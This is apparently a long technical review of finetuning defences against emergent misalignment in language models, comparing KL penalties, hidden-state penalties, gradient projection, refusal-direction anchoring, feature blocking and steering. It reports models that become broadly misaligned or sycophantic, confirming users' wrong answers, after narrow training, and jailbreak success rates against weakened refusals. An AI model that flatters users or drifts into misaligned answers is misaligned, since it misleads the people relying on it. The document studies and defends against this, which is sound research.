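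The penalty may have been much stronger in effect than 0.1. The formula does not specify whether the code sums the KL divergence over tokens or averages it, as is usual for the task loss. Summing over even ten answer tokens would raise the effective weight from 0.1 to 1, and three tokens with a probability of 0.09 each would all be correct less than once in a thousand tries. Alternatively, training may have been unable to reach the optimum. The calculation treats each position as freely adjustable, but the network has to learn a general rule through shared weights in a limited number of steps, and the penalty reduces what it gains from learning that rule. Runs on OpSwap at λ = 0.01 and 0.03, where the penalty left most in-domain learning intact, would help to separate these explanations.

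### Faroese questions and reinforcement learning

The other harmless task, FoQA, gave a different result. It consists of reading-comprehension questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers that rarely appears in the data used to train chat models. None of the original model's answers exactly matched the reference answers. Ordinary finetuning raised the exact-match rate to 41.6%, KL at λ = 0.1 raised it to 44.6%, and LDIFS at λ = 0.1 raised it to 39.5%.

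Kaczér and colleagues caution that the KL penalty's 3-point advantage may not be significant. In a separate experiment, however, they repeated ordinary finetuning on FoQA five times and averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of only 0.7 points. If runs with the KL penalty vary as little, the improvement is probably real. Either way, the penalty did no harm, which counts against the idea that λ = 0.1 was overwhelmingly strong in their code.

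FoQA probably requires smaller changes to the output probabilities, even though it looks like the harder task for an English-centred model. Its questions are extractive, so each answer is a phrase from the passage provided. The reference model may well give the right phrase a fair probability but fail the exact-match test because it puts the phrase in a sentence. If so, finetuning mostly had to teach it to answer briefly, and the balance point for such tokens is close to 1. A customer whose task resembles FoQA would then lose little from a KL penalty, but one who needs the model to go against a strong existing tendency, for example by using a familiar programming keyword in a new sense, could lose the whole benefit of finetuning.

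The study also includes reinforcement learning with GRPO on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, with KL coefficients β of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, then by the earlier formula, the optimal model would solve a problem that the reference model solves half the time nearly 100% of the time at β = 0.1, 97% at β = 0.3 and 73% at β = 1.0.

So with a coefficient of 1.0, the model can still improve on problems that it already sometimes solves. But GRPO trains the model only on answers that the model itself writes. If the correct answer has a probability of one in a million, the model will almost never produce it and so almost never receive the reward, with or without a penalty. School mathematics is therefore a poor test of whether a KL penalty would block something like OpSwap.

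### Whether LDIFS was strong enough to act

The LDIFS result has two possible explanations. Matching hidden states may be the wrong defence against emergent misalignment, because the harmful shift is small compared with the other changes the distance measures. Or the penalty may have been too weak to keep the hidden states from changing much, in which case the experiment tested something close to ordinary finetuning.

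Across a hundredfold range of λ, misalignment under LDIFS stayed close to its value without a penalty on all four training sets, within 2 points for general misalignment and 2.3 points for in-domain misalignment. Over the same range, the KL penalty went from having a modest effect to suppressing nearly all learning. On every training set, the average general misalignment rate was lower for the two highest LDIFS strengths than for the three lowest, a faint sign that the penalty was starting to have an effect. But the differences were only about 0.5 to 1.1 points, and each score comes from a single run. The two printed KL sweeps on legal data also differ from each other by as much as 1.1 points at the same λ.

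The scale of the loss also suggests a weak penalty. If the code summed squared differences over coordinates, layers and tokens, as the formula implies, then a shift of only 0.1 units in each hidden state, over five layers and 200 tokens, would add 10 to the loss at λ = 1. This is much larger than a typical task loss of about 1 per token and should have impaired in-domain learning, but the published scores show no such effect. If the code averaged over coordinates instead, even a shift of 3 units would add too little to matter. The scores fit an average much better, though the hidden states might also have needed to move very little.

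CLIP also learned its new tasks well under LDIFS, so unimpaired learning doesn't prove that a penalty is weak. But Mukhoti and colleagues showed directly that the LDIFS penalty was working, by plotting the distance between the features of the original and finetuned models throughout training. The distance was consistently lower with LDIFS than with any other method they tried. The same plot for Qwen2.5 would show whether the penalty had kept its features closer to those of the original model.

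Kaczér and colleagues also tested λ only up to 1.0, a tenth of the value that worked best for CLIP. The two scales are not directly comparable, but a sweep that produces no change has not yet covered the useful range. The tasks also differ. CLIP lost the information that separates categories of image, whereas a language model that becomes misaligned has not necessarily lost any information and may have moved along one direction that it already had.

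A fairer comparison would use settings at which both penalties reduce in-domain learning by the same amount, then compare how much general misalignment each prevents. The existing sweeps allow a limited version of this. At settings where the two penalties left about the same amount of in-domain learning, KL gave lower general misalignment on all four training sets. After legal training, for instance, KL at λ = 0.03 and LDIFS at λ = 0.1 both had in-domain rates of about 20%, but the general rate was about 19% with KL and 27% with LDIFS. The available evidence therefore favours KL among the settings tested. We don't know how much general misalignment LDIFS would prevent if λ were raised until it reduced in-domain learning as much as KL does at λ = 0.1.

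### Later comparisons at matched benefit

Two later papers compare a KL penalty at various strengths with an internal penalty, and in both the internal penalty does better. Neither tests a penalty on the whole hidden state. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalises changes in selected internal features that its procedure links to misalignment. It tests the KL penalty at nine settings from 0 to 1 on six kinds of training data. For a comparable reduction in misalignment, KL typically weakened in-domain learning and raised the training loss more than the penalty on selected features did.

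*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) gives figures that allow a closer comparison. Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through training data that does not openly express it. In one experiment on a Qwen model, ordinary finetuning produced misaligned answers 29.6% of the time. Penalising movement along a single internal direction, but only outside a permitted band, reduced this to 6.5% and left task accuracy at 99.9%.

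KL at λ = 2 reduced the misaligned rate to 9.9% but lowered task accuracy to 91.1%. At λ = 5, the misaligned rate was 3.6% and accuracy was 87.6%. Matching the single-direction penalty's misaligned rate with KL would therefore lose roughly 9 to 12 points of accuracy. The misaligned rates for these three settings had standard deviations of 3 to 5 points across runs, so their order is uncertain, but the accuracy gap is too large to dismiss as variation between runs.

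As with hidden-state penalties, the effect of a given λ for KL in one experiment is a poor guide to its effect in another. At λ = 0.5, KL lowered the misaligned rate only from 29.6% to 26.3%, whereas in the study by Kaczér and colleagues, λ = 0.1 removed about 90% of the general misalignment.

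## Measuring the penalty on separate data that represents the old behaviour

In the OpSwap experiment, the training examples were also the anchor data, so the KL penalty discouraged the model from learning the tokens that finetuning was supposed to teach. A developer can avoid this conflict by computing the penalty on separate texts. If the anchor data are ordinary conversations, learning to answer "4 + 2 =" with 8 raises the penalty only if it also changes the model's predictions in those conversations.

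The drawback is that no anchor collection covers every input. For everything outside it, the developer relies on the protection generalising.

A simple model illustrates the problem. It scores each input by adding up one weight per feature, and every input has one feature common to all inputs and one of its own. Training has to raise the score of a task input by 1. The smallest change, measured by the sum of squares, adds ½ to the common weight and ½ to the task input's own weight, so the score of every other input also rises by ½. If n anchor inputs must keep their old scores, the smallest change adds only 1/(n + 2) to the common weight and subtracts the same amount from each anchor's own weight to compensate. The scores of the remaining inputs still rise by 0.33 with one anchor and by 0.08 with ten. The anchors keep their scores exactly in both cases, so a penalty of zero on the anchor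 data is compatible with quite different amounts of change elsewhere.

### Two experiments with a small anchor set

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) compared seven methods that use a small anchor set to stop a model from generalising in unwanted ways. They kept the anchor set to less than a quarter the size of the training data. They also chose anchors that did not fully cover the contexts where the unwanted behaviour appeared, because a developer could not expect to foresee every such context.

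Their KL penalty and hidden-state penalty are

KL: β × average over anchor data of KL(π‖π₀)

Hidden states: β × average over anchor data of (1/L) Σ ‖hₗ − h₀ₗ‖²

where L is the number of layers and the sum covers all of them. The researchers call the hidden-state distance a mean squared error, although their formula sums over coordinates. The ambiguity matters less here because they plotted the trade-off between learning and preservation as a curve for most methods, instead of relying on one setting.

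The other methods were mixing the anchor examples into the training data, DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers, gradient projection, and two ways of restricting LoRA updates, Safe LoRA and O-LoRA, both of which did poorly.

In one experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to confine the harm to medicine. The anchor data were about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. An automated judge scored answers from 0 to 100. The original model never scored below 80, so they counted any lower score as misaligned. Kaczér and colleagues used a cut-off of 30, so the two studies' misalignment rates cannot be compared directly.

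Mixing in the anchor examples at normal weight slightly reduced alignment on general questions. Giving them more weight improved alignment, but the model then learned less of the medical task. Every method involved a similar trade-off. The KL penalty and DPO achieved the best balance, ahead of the hidden-state penalty, and longer training improved the KL penalty's balance further. Results varied little between runs. DPO had the advantage of training on examples of misaligned answers to avoid, which the KL penalty did not use.

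In the other experiment, on sycophancy, the researchers trained a Gemma model with about 2 billion parameters to find greatest common divisors. In some examples the user asked for the answer, and in others the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The proposed answers were always correct, so the training responses always confirmed them. The model got better at mathematics, including remainder problems, which were not in the training data. It also began to confirm wrong answers in mathematics, and to a lesser extent wrong claims about capital cities and medicine, even when it answered correctly if the user didn't propose an answer.

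The anchor data consisted of conversations in which the assistant corrected users about capital cities. The KL and hidden-state penalties both looked promising, and gradient projection had the best combination of mathematical skill and low sycophancy. Even with six random seeds, the confidence intervals were wide for every method, so the order of these three is uncertain. According to the post's summary, a simple KL penalty beats more sophisticated methods, which fits the medical experiment better than this one.

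The sycophancy result is more encouraging for hidden-state penalties than the LDIFS result of Kaczér and colleagues, who measured the penalty on the training data and saw almost no effect on misalignment. But the experiments also differ in the model, the unwanted trait and the layers compared, so the choice of anchor data may not explain why the results differ.

### Gradient projection

Gradient projection adds no penalty to the loss. It changes the direction of each training step. Let g be the gradient of the task loss and a the gradient of the loss on the anchor examples. The method replaces g with

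g′ = g − (g · a / ‖a‖²) a

which removes the part of g that lies along a. If g is (3, 4) and a is (0, 2), then g′ is (3, 0). A small enough step along g′ leaves the average anchor loss unchanged.

An output or hidden-state penalty has no gradient until the model has begun to drift, whereas projection can act from the first step. But plain projection doesn't correct drift that has already happened, so small errors can accumulate. It also protects only the average loss over the anchor examples, which can stay constant while the loss rises on some of them and falls on others. Azarbal and colleagues passed the projected gradient g′ through the optimiser. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale each coordinate separately, so the resulting step may no longer be perpendicular to the anchor gradient a.

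*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines projection with a KL penalty. It projects only when the task step would damage the anchor behaviour (g · a < 0), and then adds the anchor gradient to the step. The anchor loss is KL(π₀‖π) on harmful requests paired with safe replies.

They finetuned Gemma-3-4B to classify the sentiment of film reviews, with some harmful examples among the 1,000 training examples. The table shows the results when a fifth of the training data was harmful and each of the three defences used 100 anchor examples.

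| Method | Harmful replies | Accuracy on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 54.1% | 94.4% |
| Mixing in the anchor examples | 32.7% | 93.8% |
| Projection, training on the anchor answers | 11.7% | 93.7% |
| Projection with KL | 4.4% | 93.5% |

Projection may account for only part of the improvement. The cosine between the two gradients was only −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful, so on average the projection removed a component about 5% as long as the task gradient. The method also adds an anchor gradient at every step, which gives the anchor examples far more weight than they would have if 100 of them were mixed into 1,000 other examples.

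Yi and colleagues found no conflict between the gradients when the training data were harmless (a cosine of 0.02), but *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports mostly negative correlations even for mathematics and code. It also reports that the safety gradient lies in a few directions, which helps projection because there is less to remove from the task gradient.

### Why a penalty can beat training on the anchor examples

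A commenter on the post by Azarbal and colleagues was surprised by how much the KL penalty outperformed mixing. The commenter argued that if the reference model generated the anchor answers, the penalty should have much the same effect as adding more anchor examples.

The mathematics supports this, with a qualification. For answers y sampled from the reference model,

average of −log π(y) = KL(π₀‖π) + constant

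The cross-entropy of the finetuned model π on answers sampled from the reference model π₀ equals KL(π₀‖π) plus the entropy of π₀'s answers, which training cannot change. Lambert notes that the source of the samples determines which direction of KL the training minimises. Azarbal and colleagues penalised KL(π‖π₀) instead, but the two directions are nearly equal when π stays close to π₀.

The equation holds only for an average over many sampled answers, but a small anchor set usually has one answer per prompt. Suppose the reference model begins its reply with "Yes" (probability 0.6) or "No" (0.4), and the sampled answer begins with "Yes". Training on that answer pushes the probability of "Yes" towards 1 from the first step, whereas the KL penalty is lowest when the probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4. The KL penalty also compares the two models' probabilities across the whole vocabulary at every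 position, so each example provides much more information.

One of the researchers replied to the reader with a different explanation. The anchor answers came from a preference dataset, not from Qwen. In such a dataset the preferred answer only has to be better than the rejected one, and some of the preferred answers were not especially well aligned. Mixing trained the model to imitate those answers, whereas the KL penalty used the same text but compared the model's predictions with Qwen's. The researcher agreed that the experiment was worth repeating with answers sampled from the reference model.

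Kaczér and colleagues later ran a similar comparison with Qwen2.5-7B. They added harmless requests to their four harmful training sets, increasing the data by 5%. One version used the replies supplied with the requests, and the other used replies the original model had written. The table gives the percentages of misaligned and incoherent answers to general questions.

| Training data | Misaligned, supplied replies | Misaligned, own replies | Incoherent, supplied replies | Incoherent, own replies |
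|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.6 | 0.7 | 14.6 | 12.1 |
| Legal | 2.3 | 1.3 | 20.0 | 16.1 |
| Medical | 4.4 | 4.9 | 13.3 | 12.7 |
| Security | 1.4 | 0.6 | 26.1 | 17.0 |

Using the model's own replies led to fewer incoherent answers on all four sets, but had no consistent effect on misalignment. Each score comes from a single run. Who wrote the replies therefore seems to affect general quality, but it probably does not explain why mixing failed for Azarbal and colleagues.

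The content of the anchor examples may explain more of the difference than their number. Mixing worked well for Kaczér and colleagues with about 270 added examples, whose requests covered a wide range of subjects, while about 300 examples didn't help in the other study. Azarbal and colleagues also found that a more varied safety dataset worked better than their original one, which had only 221 unique examples.

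The results of Yi and colleagues suggest that full distributions help most when anchor data are scarce. With only ten anchor examples, their method left 4.6% of replies harmful when it used KL and 31.5% when it trained on the safe anchor answers. Those answers came from an existing dataset, so this comparison also does not separate the two explanations. KL used nearly twice as much memory-time as training on the answers.

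### How protection fades with distance

Azarbal and colleagues found that anchor data mainly protected behaviour on similar subjects. Of the corrections used as anchor data in the sycophancy experiment, only those about greatest common divisors stopped the model from confirming wrong answers on that subject. The researchers call this link between similarity and protection anecdotal, so they built a toy experiment to examine it.

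A Gemma model was taught to name a colour when given a point on a plane and a trigger word. The triggers came from seven categories: objects, animals, foods, actions, positive emotions, negative emotions and random strings such as "kf4w6ec". For the six categories of real words, the answer was orange or green depending on the position of the point. For random strings, it was green or blue. The model learned this perfectly, including for triggers it had not seen.

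The researchers then finetuned the model on nine positive-emotion words with a new rule, under which the answer was blue or orange. The model learned the new rule but also applied it to all the other categories, where its accuracy fell to zero.

Next, they added examples with one trigger from another category, paired with 20 points and the old colours. The model usually learned the right answers for that trigger but still failed on others in the same category. This resembles the simple model with one anchor, where most of the unwanted change remained. With random strings, however, adding a single string restored much of the accuracy on others.

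Adding more triggers from one category improved accuracy across that category. When the triggers were objects, foods, actions or animals, accuracy eventually improved in other categories too. Accuracy rose most slowly for negative emotions, even with more examples, and the gains rarely extended to other categories.

The researchers attribute these differences to semantic distance from positive emotions, the category with the new rule. "Sad" is close in meaning to "happy", so it is hard to change the answer for "happy" while preserving it for "sad", whereas a random string is easy to separate. But random strings also had their own colour rule from the start, so the model may already have processed them separately, which could explain their quick recovery even if distance played no role. The toy experiment used only mixing, so it does not show whether KL or hidden-state penalties generalise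 further from the same anchors.

Anchors work best when they are close to the behaviour that needs protection, and behaviour close to the new task is the hardest to protect. Research on emergent misalignment suggests that behaviour close to the new task also needs protection most. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that the distance between hidden states for a question and those for the training data strongly predicts how harmful the finetuned model's answer will be. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that hidden states for evaluation prompts and training prompts shifted in moderately or strongly similar ways. The reference model's activations on the evaluation prompts could also predict the alignment scores after finetuning.

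A developer could use this to choose anchors before training. They would run candidate prompts through the reference model and pick those whose hidden states are close to those of the training data but whose answers should not change. This would put the anchors where spillover is most likely, but none of these studies tested the procedure.

### Keeping harmful advice within medicine

Soligo and Turner's team used anchors of roughly this kind in an experiment they described in the forum post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. They trained a 48-layer chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. After ordinary finetuning, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

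Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not produce a model that gave bad medical advice without becoming broadly misaligned. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. Broad misalignment fell to zero with one bad example for every twelve good ones, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

The researchers then computed a KL penalty on non-medical anchor data. They gave GPT-4o each medical question with its good and bad answers, and asked it to write an example in another field, such as finance, that matched the structure as closely as possible. The penalty covered both the good and the bad answers. With this penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. It therefore learned the medical task at least as well as under ordinary finetuning.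 In contrast, the KL penalty that Kaczér and colleagues measured on medical training data reduced in-domain learning by about a third at its main setting. The models and tests differ, but this is what one would expect if a penalty on separate data doesn't interfere with learning the task.

Some models trained with a smaller penalty coefficient gave no misaligned answers, but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the finetuned weights. Training had still taught them the general trait, and the penalty had only kept it too weak to show. With a higher coefficient, scaling did not produce the trait. Scaling is therefore a useful test for any penalty that appears to have worked.

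Even the models that passed this test became generally misaligned again when the researchers removed the penalty and continued training on the medical data. This happened with both LoRA adapters and a steering vector, which is a single trained vector added to the hidden states at one layer.

The general solution had a lower task loss and involved a smaller weight change, which helps explain the return. It was also more stable, since its loss rose more slowly when the researchers added noise to the weights.

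The reason the general solution fits medical data better is less clear. In the discussion under the post, one of the researchers suggested that a narrow model must first detect that a question is medical, and that occasional failures to do so greatly increase its loss. Suppose a general model always gives the correct training token, here a harmful one, a probability of 0.5. Its average loss is 0.69. A narrow model that gives the token a probability of 0.55 in 98% of cases but 0.0001 in the rest has a higher average loss of 0.77. A reader objected that models can easily recognise medical questions, so such failures should be rare. The researchers had not yet measured them.

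Azarbal and colleagues' medical experiment covered the first part of this test, whether a penalty can confine bad advice to medicine, and KL did better than a hidden-state penalty. They do not report scaling up the weights or continuing training without the penalty, and the experiments in the forum post used only KL. There is little reason to expect the effect of a hidden-state penalty to last after the penalty is removed, because the general solution's advantage lies in the task loss, which is the same whichever distance the developer uses. Readers suggested restricting the hidden-state penalty to selected directions, which might make it better at confining the harm while it is active.

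### When the new behaviour should be broad

A penalty measured on separate anchor data leaves the model free to learn the new task only if that task is narrow. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) argues that experiments on narrow tasks therefore make KL penalties look better than they are. A penalty on varied anchor data limits every kind of generalisation, so it appears to succeed when the developer doesn't want the model to generalise at all.

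They designed nine experiments in which the training data showed one trait that should generalise and another that should not. In one, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on harmful advice about extreme sports that they had translated into French. They wanted the model to answer in French on all subjects without becoming misaligned. Their KL penalty used No Robots, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, as anchor data.

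The KL penalty had the worst average trade-off of the four established methods tested across the nine experiments, even with the best of three coefficients chosen for each experiment. The confidence intervals are wide, and results varied greatly between experiments. The coefficients also ranged only from 0.01 to 0.1, so a wider sweep might have found a better setting for some experiments.

The difficulty would remain at any setting. Suppose the anchors are ordinary requests with English answers. A model that starts to answer everything in French must change its predictions at the first word of each reply, and the penalty opposes that change just as it opposes a misaligned reply. A hidden-state penalty on the same anchors has the same drawback, because the hidden state before the first word must change for that word to be French.

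## Protecting selected directions instead of the whole hidden state

A whole-state penalty may oppose a large, useful change more strongly than a small, harmful one. If the developer knows which directions carry the behaviour that must not change, the penalty can cover those alone:

penalty = λ × ‖P(h − h₀)‖²

P projects a vector onto k chosen directions and discards the rest. If the directions v₁ to vₖ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, the penalty equals λ × Σ (vᵢ · h − vᵢ · h₀)². Its gradient with respect to h is 2λP(h − h₀), so the penalty resists changes to the hidden state only along the chosen directions.

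Suppose a hidden state has three coordinates, and the direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) controls refusals. One possible change is (1.8, 2.4, 0), which is 3 units along v. Another is (−4, 3, 10), which is perpendicular to v and helps with the new task.

| Change | Whole-state penalty (λ = 1) | Subspace penalty (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Along the refusal direction | 9 | 9 |
| Useful for the task | 125 | 0 |

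The whole-state penalty is nearly 14 times larger for the useful change than for the harmful one. The subspace penalty is larger for the harmful change, and the developer can raise λ without penalizing the useful change at all. Useful and harmful changes rarely separate this cleanly in a real model, but a real model has many more dimensions. A random movement in 4,096 dimensions has, on average, only about 0.5% of its squared length within a given set of 20 perpendicular directions.

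### Finding the directions

The simplest way to find a direction is to take a difference of means. The developer runs two contrasting sets of prompts through the model, such as harmful and harmless requests, averages the hidden states of each set at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other. The result, scaled to unit length, is the direction. If the two sets also differ in some other respect, such as topic or prompt length, the direction will partly reflect that too.

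Principal component analysis finds directions without using labels. Given a large collection of hidden states, or of changes in hidden states, it finds the direction along which they vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The first few components often account for much of the variation, but a direction with a lot of variation may have little to do with the behaviour to be preserved.

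A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that breaks hidden states into many more features than they have coordinates. Its encoder turns a hidden state into feature activations, nearly all zero, and its decoder approximately rebuilds the hidden state as a weighted sum of feature directions. The autoencoder in *BLOCK-EM* has about 131,000 features for hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Many such features correspond to something a person can recognise.

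None of these methods shows that a direction causes the behaviour. To test that, researchers steer the model by adding the direction to its hidden states or removing it while the model runs, and check whether the behaviour changes.

### Holding the refusal direction in place

Finetuning a chat model on entirely harmless data can weaken its refusals. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, looked for the cause in the model's refusal direction. They computed this direction at every layer as the difference between the mean hidden states for harmful and harmless instructions. When they recomputed it during finetuning, it had rotated away from the original in all three models, and much of the rotation happened in the first of ten passes through the data.

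Their penalty holds each training example's position along the original direction r:

penalty = α × Σ |r · h − r · h₀|

The sum covers every layer and every token of the answer. As printed, the formula uses the size of the change instead of its square, so the penalty's gradient does not weaken as the change gets smaller.

Du and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 general conversations. They then made harmful requests, directly and with four kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around refusals). They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no phrase from a list of stock harmless phrases. The table shows the average success rate in percent.

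| Model | Before finetuning | Ordinary finetuning | Light penalty throughout | Strong penalty early only | Strong early penalty and safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1 | 61.2 | 28.8 | 20.5 | 12.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.7 | 71.3 | 62.7 | 37.9 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.9 | 69.1 | 36.3 | 33.5 | 17.6 |

The models still learned the task with the penalty. Ordinary finetuning raised Llama 2's reasoning accuracy from 41.6% to 66.0%, and the three versions of the penalty raised it to between 66.2% and 67.0%. On the other two models, no version scored more than 0.4 points below ordinary finetuning.

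Even with only a single direction protected, a strong penalty throughout training (α of 1 or 2, instead of 0.1 or 0.2) reduced the gains in reasoning, though it also reduced successful attacks further. The researchers therefore applied the strong penalty only in an initial stage, of about four passes for the Llama models and sixteen for Qwen2, and then finetuned without it. Most of the protection lasted. By contrast, emergent misalignment came back when Soligo and Turner's team removed their KL penalty. However, their later training data were harmful and kept pushing the model towards misalignment, whereas training on reasoning problems does little to discourage refusals.

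When the training data also included 100 examples of compliance with harmful requests, Llama 2's attack success rate was 67.1% with ordinary finetuning, 56.0% with the light penalty and 39.8% with the strong early one. Either the light penalty was too weak to limit movement along the protected direction, or the model learned to comply without moving far along it.

The safety data in the last column were 1,000 extra examples. Ordinary training examples are nearly all harmless, so they lie on one side of the refusal direction. The extra examples gave the penalty anchor points on the other side and also taught the model safe behaviour directly. On Llama 2, adding them without any penalty reduced successful attacks to 35.3%, so both the data and the penalty contributed to the 12.9% result. With the same extra data, another method called SWAT, which shifts learning into the parts of the network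 that affect safety least, reached 11.0% on Llama 3, close to the penalty's 9.2%.

The comparison shows that preserving one direction in the hidden state can protect refusals with little loss in reasoning performance. It did not include an output KL penalty, so it does not show that this works better than preserving the outputs. The tests covered only reasoning and attacks, so a model that refused harmless requests more often after finetuning could have scored just as well.

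The refusal direction can change even if every position along r stays fixed. Suppose the average hidden states for harmful and harmless requests start 10 units apart, entirely along r. If finetuning adds a difference of 10 units along a perpendicular direction, the penalty is zero, but the new difference of means has a cosine of only 0.71 with r. In practice, the penalty did keep the recomputed direction closer to the original, especially in the deeper layers. It worked better at all layers than at the last layer alone. On Llama 2, for example, the attack success rate was 28.8% with every layer and 48.3% with only the last.

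### Blocking the features behind emergent misalignment

*BLOCK-EM* looked for directions by comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a copy that had become misaligned after finetuning on bad financial advice. It ran both models on 44 test prompts and recorded how much each autoencoder feature had changed at layer 20 of 32. It kept the 250 features that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most.

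Many of those features could have changed without affecting behaviour, so the researchers tested each one by steering with it. A useful feature had to make the original model misaligned when steered in one direction and repair the misaligned model when steered in the other. For each of the best candidates, they found the strongest steering that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They then ranked the candidates by their effect at that strength and chose the top 20 to block.

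They then finetuned the original model again with a one-sided penalty. If z is a feature's activation in the model being trained and z₀ its activation in the reference model, a feature that rises with misalignment adds

max(0, z − z₀)²

to the penalty, and a feature that falls with misalignment adds max(0, z₀ − z)². A rise from 2 to 5 in a feature of the first kind costs 9, while a fall from 2 to 1 costs nothing. This differs from the projection formula in two ways. It allows movement in the safe direction, and it measures movement through the autoencoder's encoder, which is not a linear projection.

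Without the penalty, the finance model gave misaligned answers to 40% of held-out general questions. The share fell to 21% at λ = 1,000 and to 2.8% at λ = 100,000, though 12% of answers were incoherent at the higher strength. The penalty does not constrain the layers above layer 20, so finetuning can change them in ways that counteract it. When the researchers froze those layers, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% while incoherence stayed near its level without the penalty.

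The same 20 features also worked for other training sets. Averaged over six subjects, λ = 13,000 reduced emergent misalignment by 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the models became 4.1% less successful, in relative terms, at giving the bad advice they were trained to give. A variant with 42 features appears to do better and even to improve learning of the narrow task, but the paper reports that improvement as 40% in one place and 25% in another for what seems to be the same setting.

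Several controls suggest that the choice of features mattered. Penalising 20 random features did not reduce misalignment, and penalising the 20 that had changed most, chosen without the steering tests, reduced it only partly. Randomly swapping the directions in which features were blocked also weakened the effect. Misalignment dropped sharply only once the penalty covered about 13 features, so no single feature seems to be responsible.

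Besides the output KL penalty, blocking also outperformed prompting the model to misbehave during training, steering after training, and preventive steering.

### Adding or removing a direction during training

Preventive steering changes the hidden states during training instead of penalising their movement. Kaczér and colleagues took the method from *Persona Vectors* (2025). They computed an "evil" vector as the difference of means between a model's answers under an evil system prompt and its answers under a helpful one, using only questions where both prompts had the intended effect. They added α times this vector to the hidden states at one layer during finetuning and stopped adding it afterwards.

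Suppose harmful training answers are easiest to predict when the hidden states have a component of 5 along the evil vector, and the original model has a component of 0. Ordinary finetuning changes the weights until they supply the 5. If the developer adds 5 during finetuning, the task loss doesn't push the weights in that direction, and the component returns to 0 when the developer stops adding the vector. If the developer adds 8, the weights learn to supply −3, and the finished model is further from the trait than the original model was.

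The table compares the percentage of misaligned answers from Qwen2.5-7B under steering at α = 5 and under the KL penalty at λ = 0.1. On in-domain questions, misaligned answers count as learning.

| Training data | General, KL | General, steering | In-domain, no defence | In-domain, KL | In-domain, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.38 | 0.08 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 51.3 |
| Legal | 2.21 | 1.00 | 22.7 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
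| Medical | 1.58 | 0.17 | 51.7 | 35.8 | 29.7 |
| Security | 2.04 | 1.75 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 6.2 |

Steering prevented general misalignment better than KL on all four datasets. It preserved in-domain learning on the code dataset, but on the other three it lost even more in-domain learning than KL did. Bad legal or medical advice probably depends on the same trait that the added vector supplies, so removing the vector also removes much of the bad advice. Writing insecure code seems to depend on that trait much less.

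Steering did not hurt performance on harmless supervised tasks. In OpSwap, where the KL penalty had blocked learning entirely, steered models scored 32% to 39% on the tiers with redefined symbols, about the same as models given ordinary finetuning. On the Faroese questions, steering raised the exact-match rate from 41.6% to 48.8%, and it also raised the rate in runs with other random seeds.

Reinforcement learning gave the opposite result. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on school mathematics and averaged accuracy over three seeds.

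| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3% |
| GRPO | 90.7% |
| GRPO with KL, β = 0.1 | 87.7% |
| GRPO with steering, α = 1 | 66.0% |
| GRPO with steering, α = 5 | 38.3% |

At α = 1, the model gained nothing from training, and at α = 5, which had worked well in supervised finetuning, it ended far worse than it began. This is possibly because supervised finetuning supplies the correct answers, whereas in reinforcement learning the model has to produce them itself. If the added vector makes its attempts worse, the model gets few rewards to learn from, and whatever it does learn depends on a vector that is removed after training. The experiment does not test this explanation. The KL penalty, which was the riskier choice for OpSwap, lowered the score by only 3 points here.

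Concept ablation finetuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes directions out instead. Developers choose directions that represent an unwanted concept and remove them from the hidden states during training:

h ← h − (v · h)v

Concept ablation removes the hidden state's component along a concept's direction v during finetuning. Later layers receive a component of zero along v however the weights change, so the model cannot lower its task loss by using the concept. The developer stops the ablation after training. Unlike a subspace penalty, ablation doesn't hold the component at its old value. A weight change that happens to shift the component has no effect on the loss during training, so nothing corrects the shift. *BLOCK-EM* lists concept ablation as related work but does not include it among its baselines, so its results don't show how ablation compares with blocking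 or a KL penalty.

### When nobody knows the direction in advance

All these methods require the developer to know what to protect. Du and colleagues needed examples of harmful requests, and the blocking method needed a model that already showed the unwanted behaviour. A company that finetunes models for customers may not know which traits a new dataset will produce. A penalty on outputs or on the whole hidden state at least covers changes that nobody anticipated.

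One search for features can serve more than one training run when the aim is to prevent the same kind of misalignment. The 20 features found with financial advice also worked for legal, medical and other data, and features found with health advice worked for finance. Computing an evil vector took less than an hour on one GPU. But the transfer tests covered only that kind of misalignment, and all their datasets consisted of deliberately bad advice or vulnerable code, so there is no evidence here that those 20 features would catch other changes, such as sycophancy or the loss of a language.

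A reader of the post by Azarbal and colleagues suggested ways to choose a subspace without naming a trait, none of which has been tested on this problem. The penalty could apply to the main directions given by a singular value decomposition. It could also leave out the directions that carry the input tokens and the part of the residual stream that the final matrix reads, which the reader estimated to be about three-quarters of the stream. The penalty would then act on the model's internal processing rather than directly on its inputs or outputs. The reader also suggested keeping only the directions that the model writes to on the anchor task, or those to which performance on that task is most sensitive.

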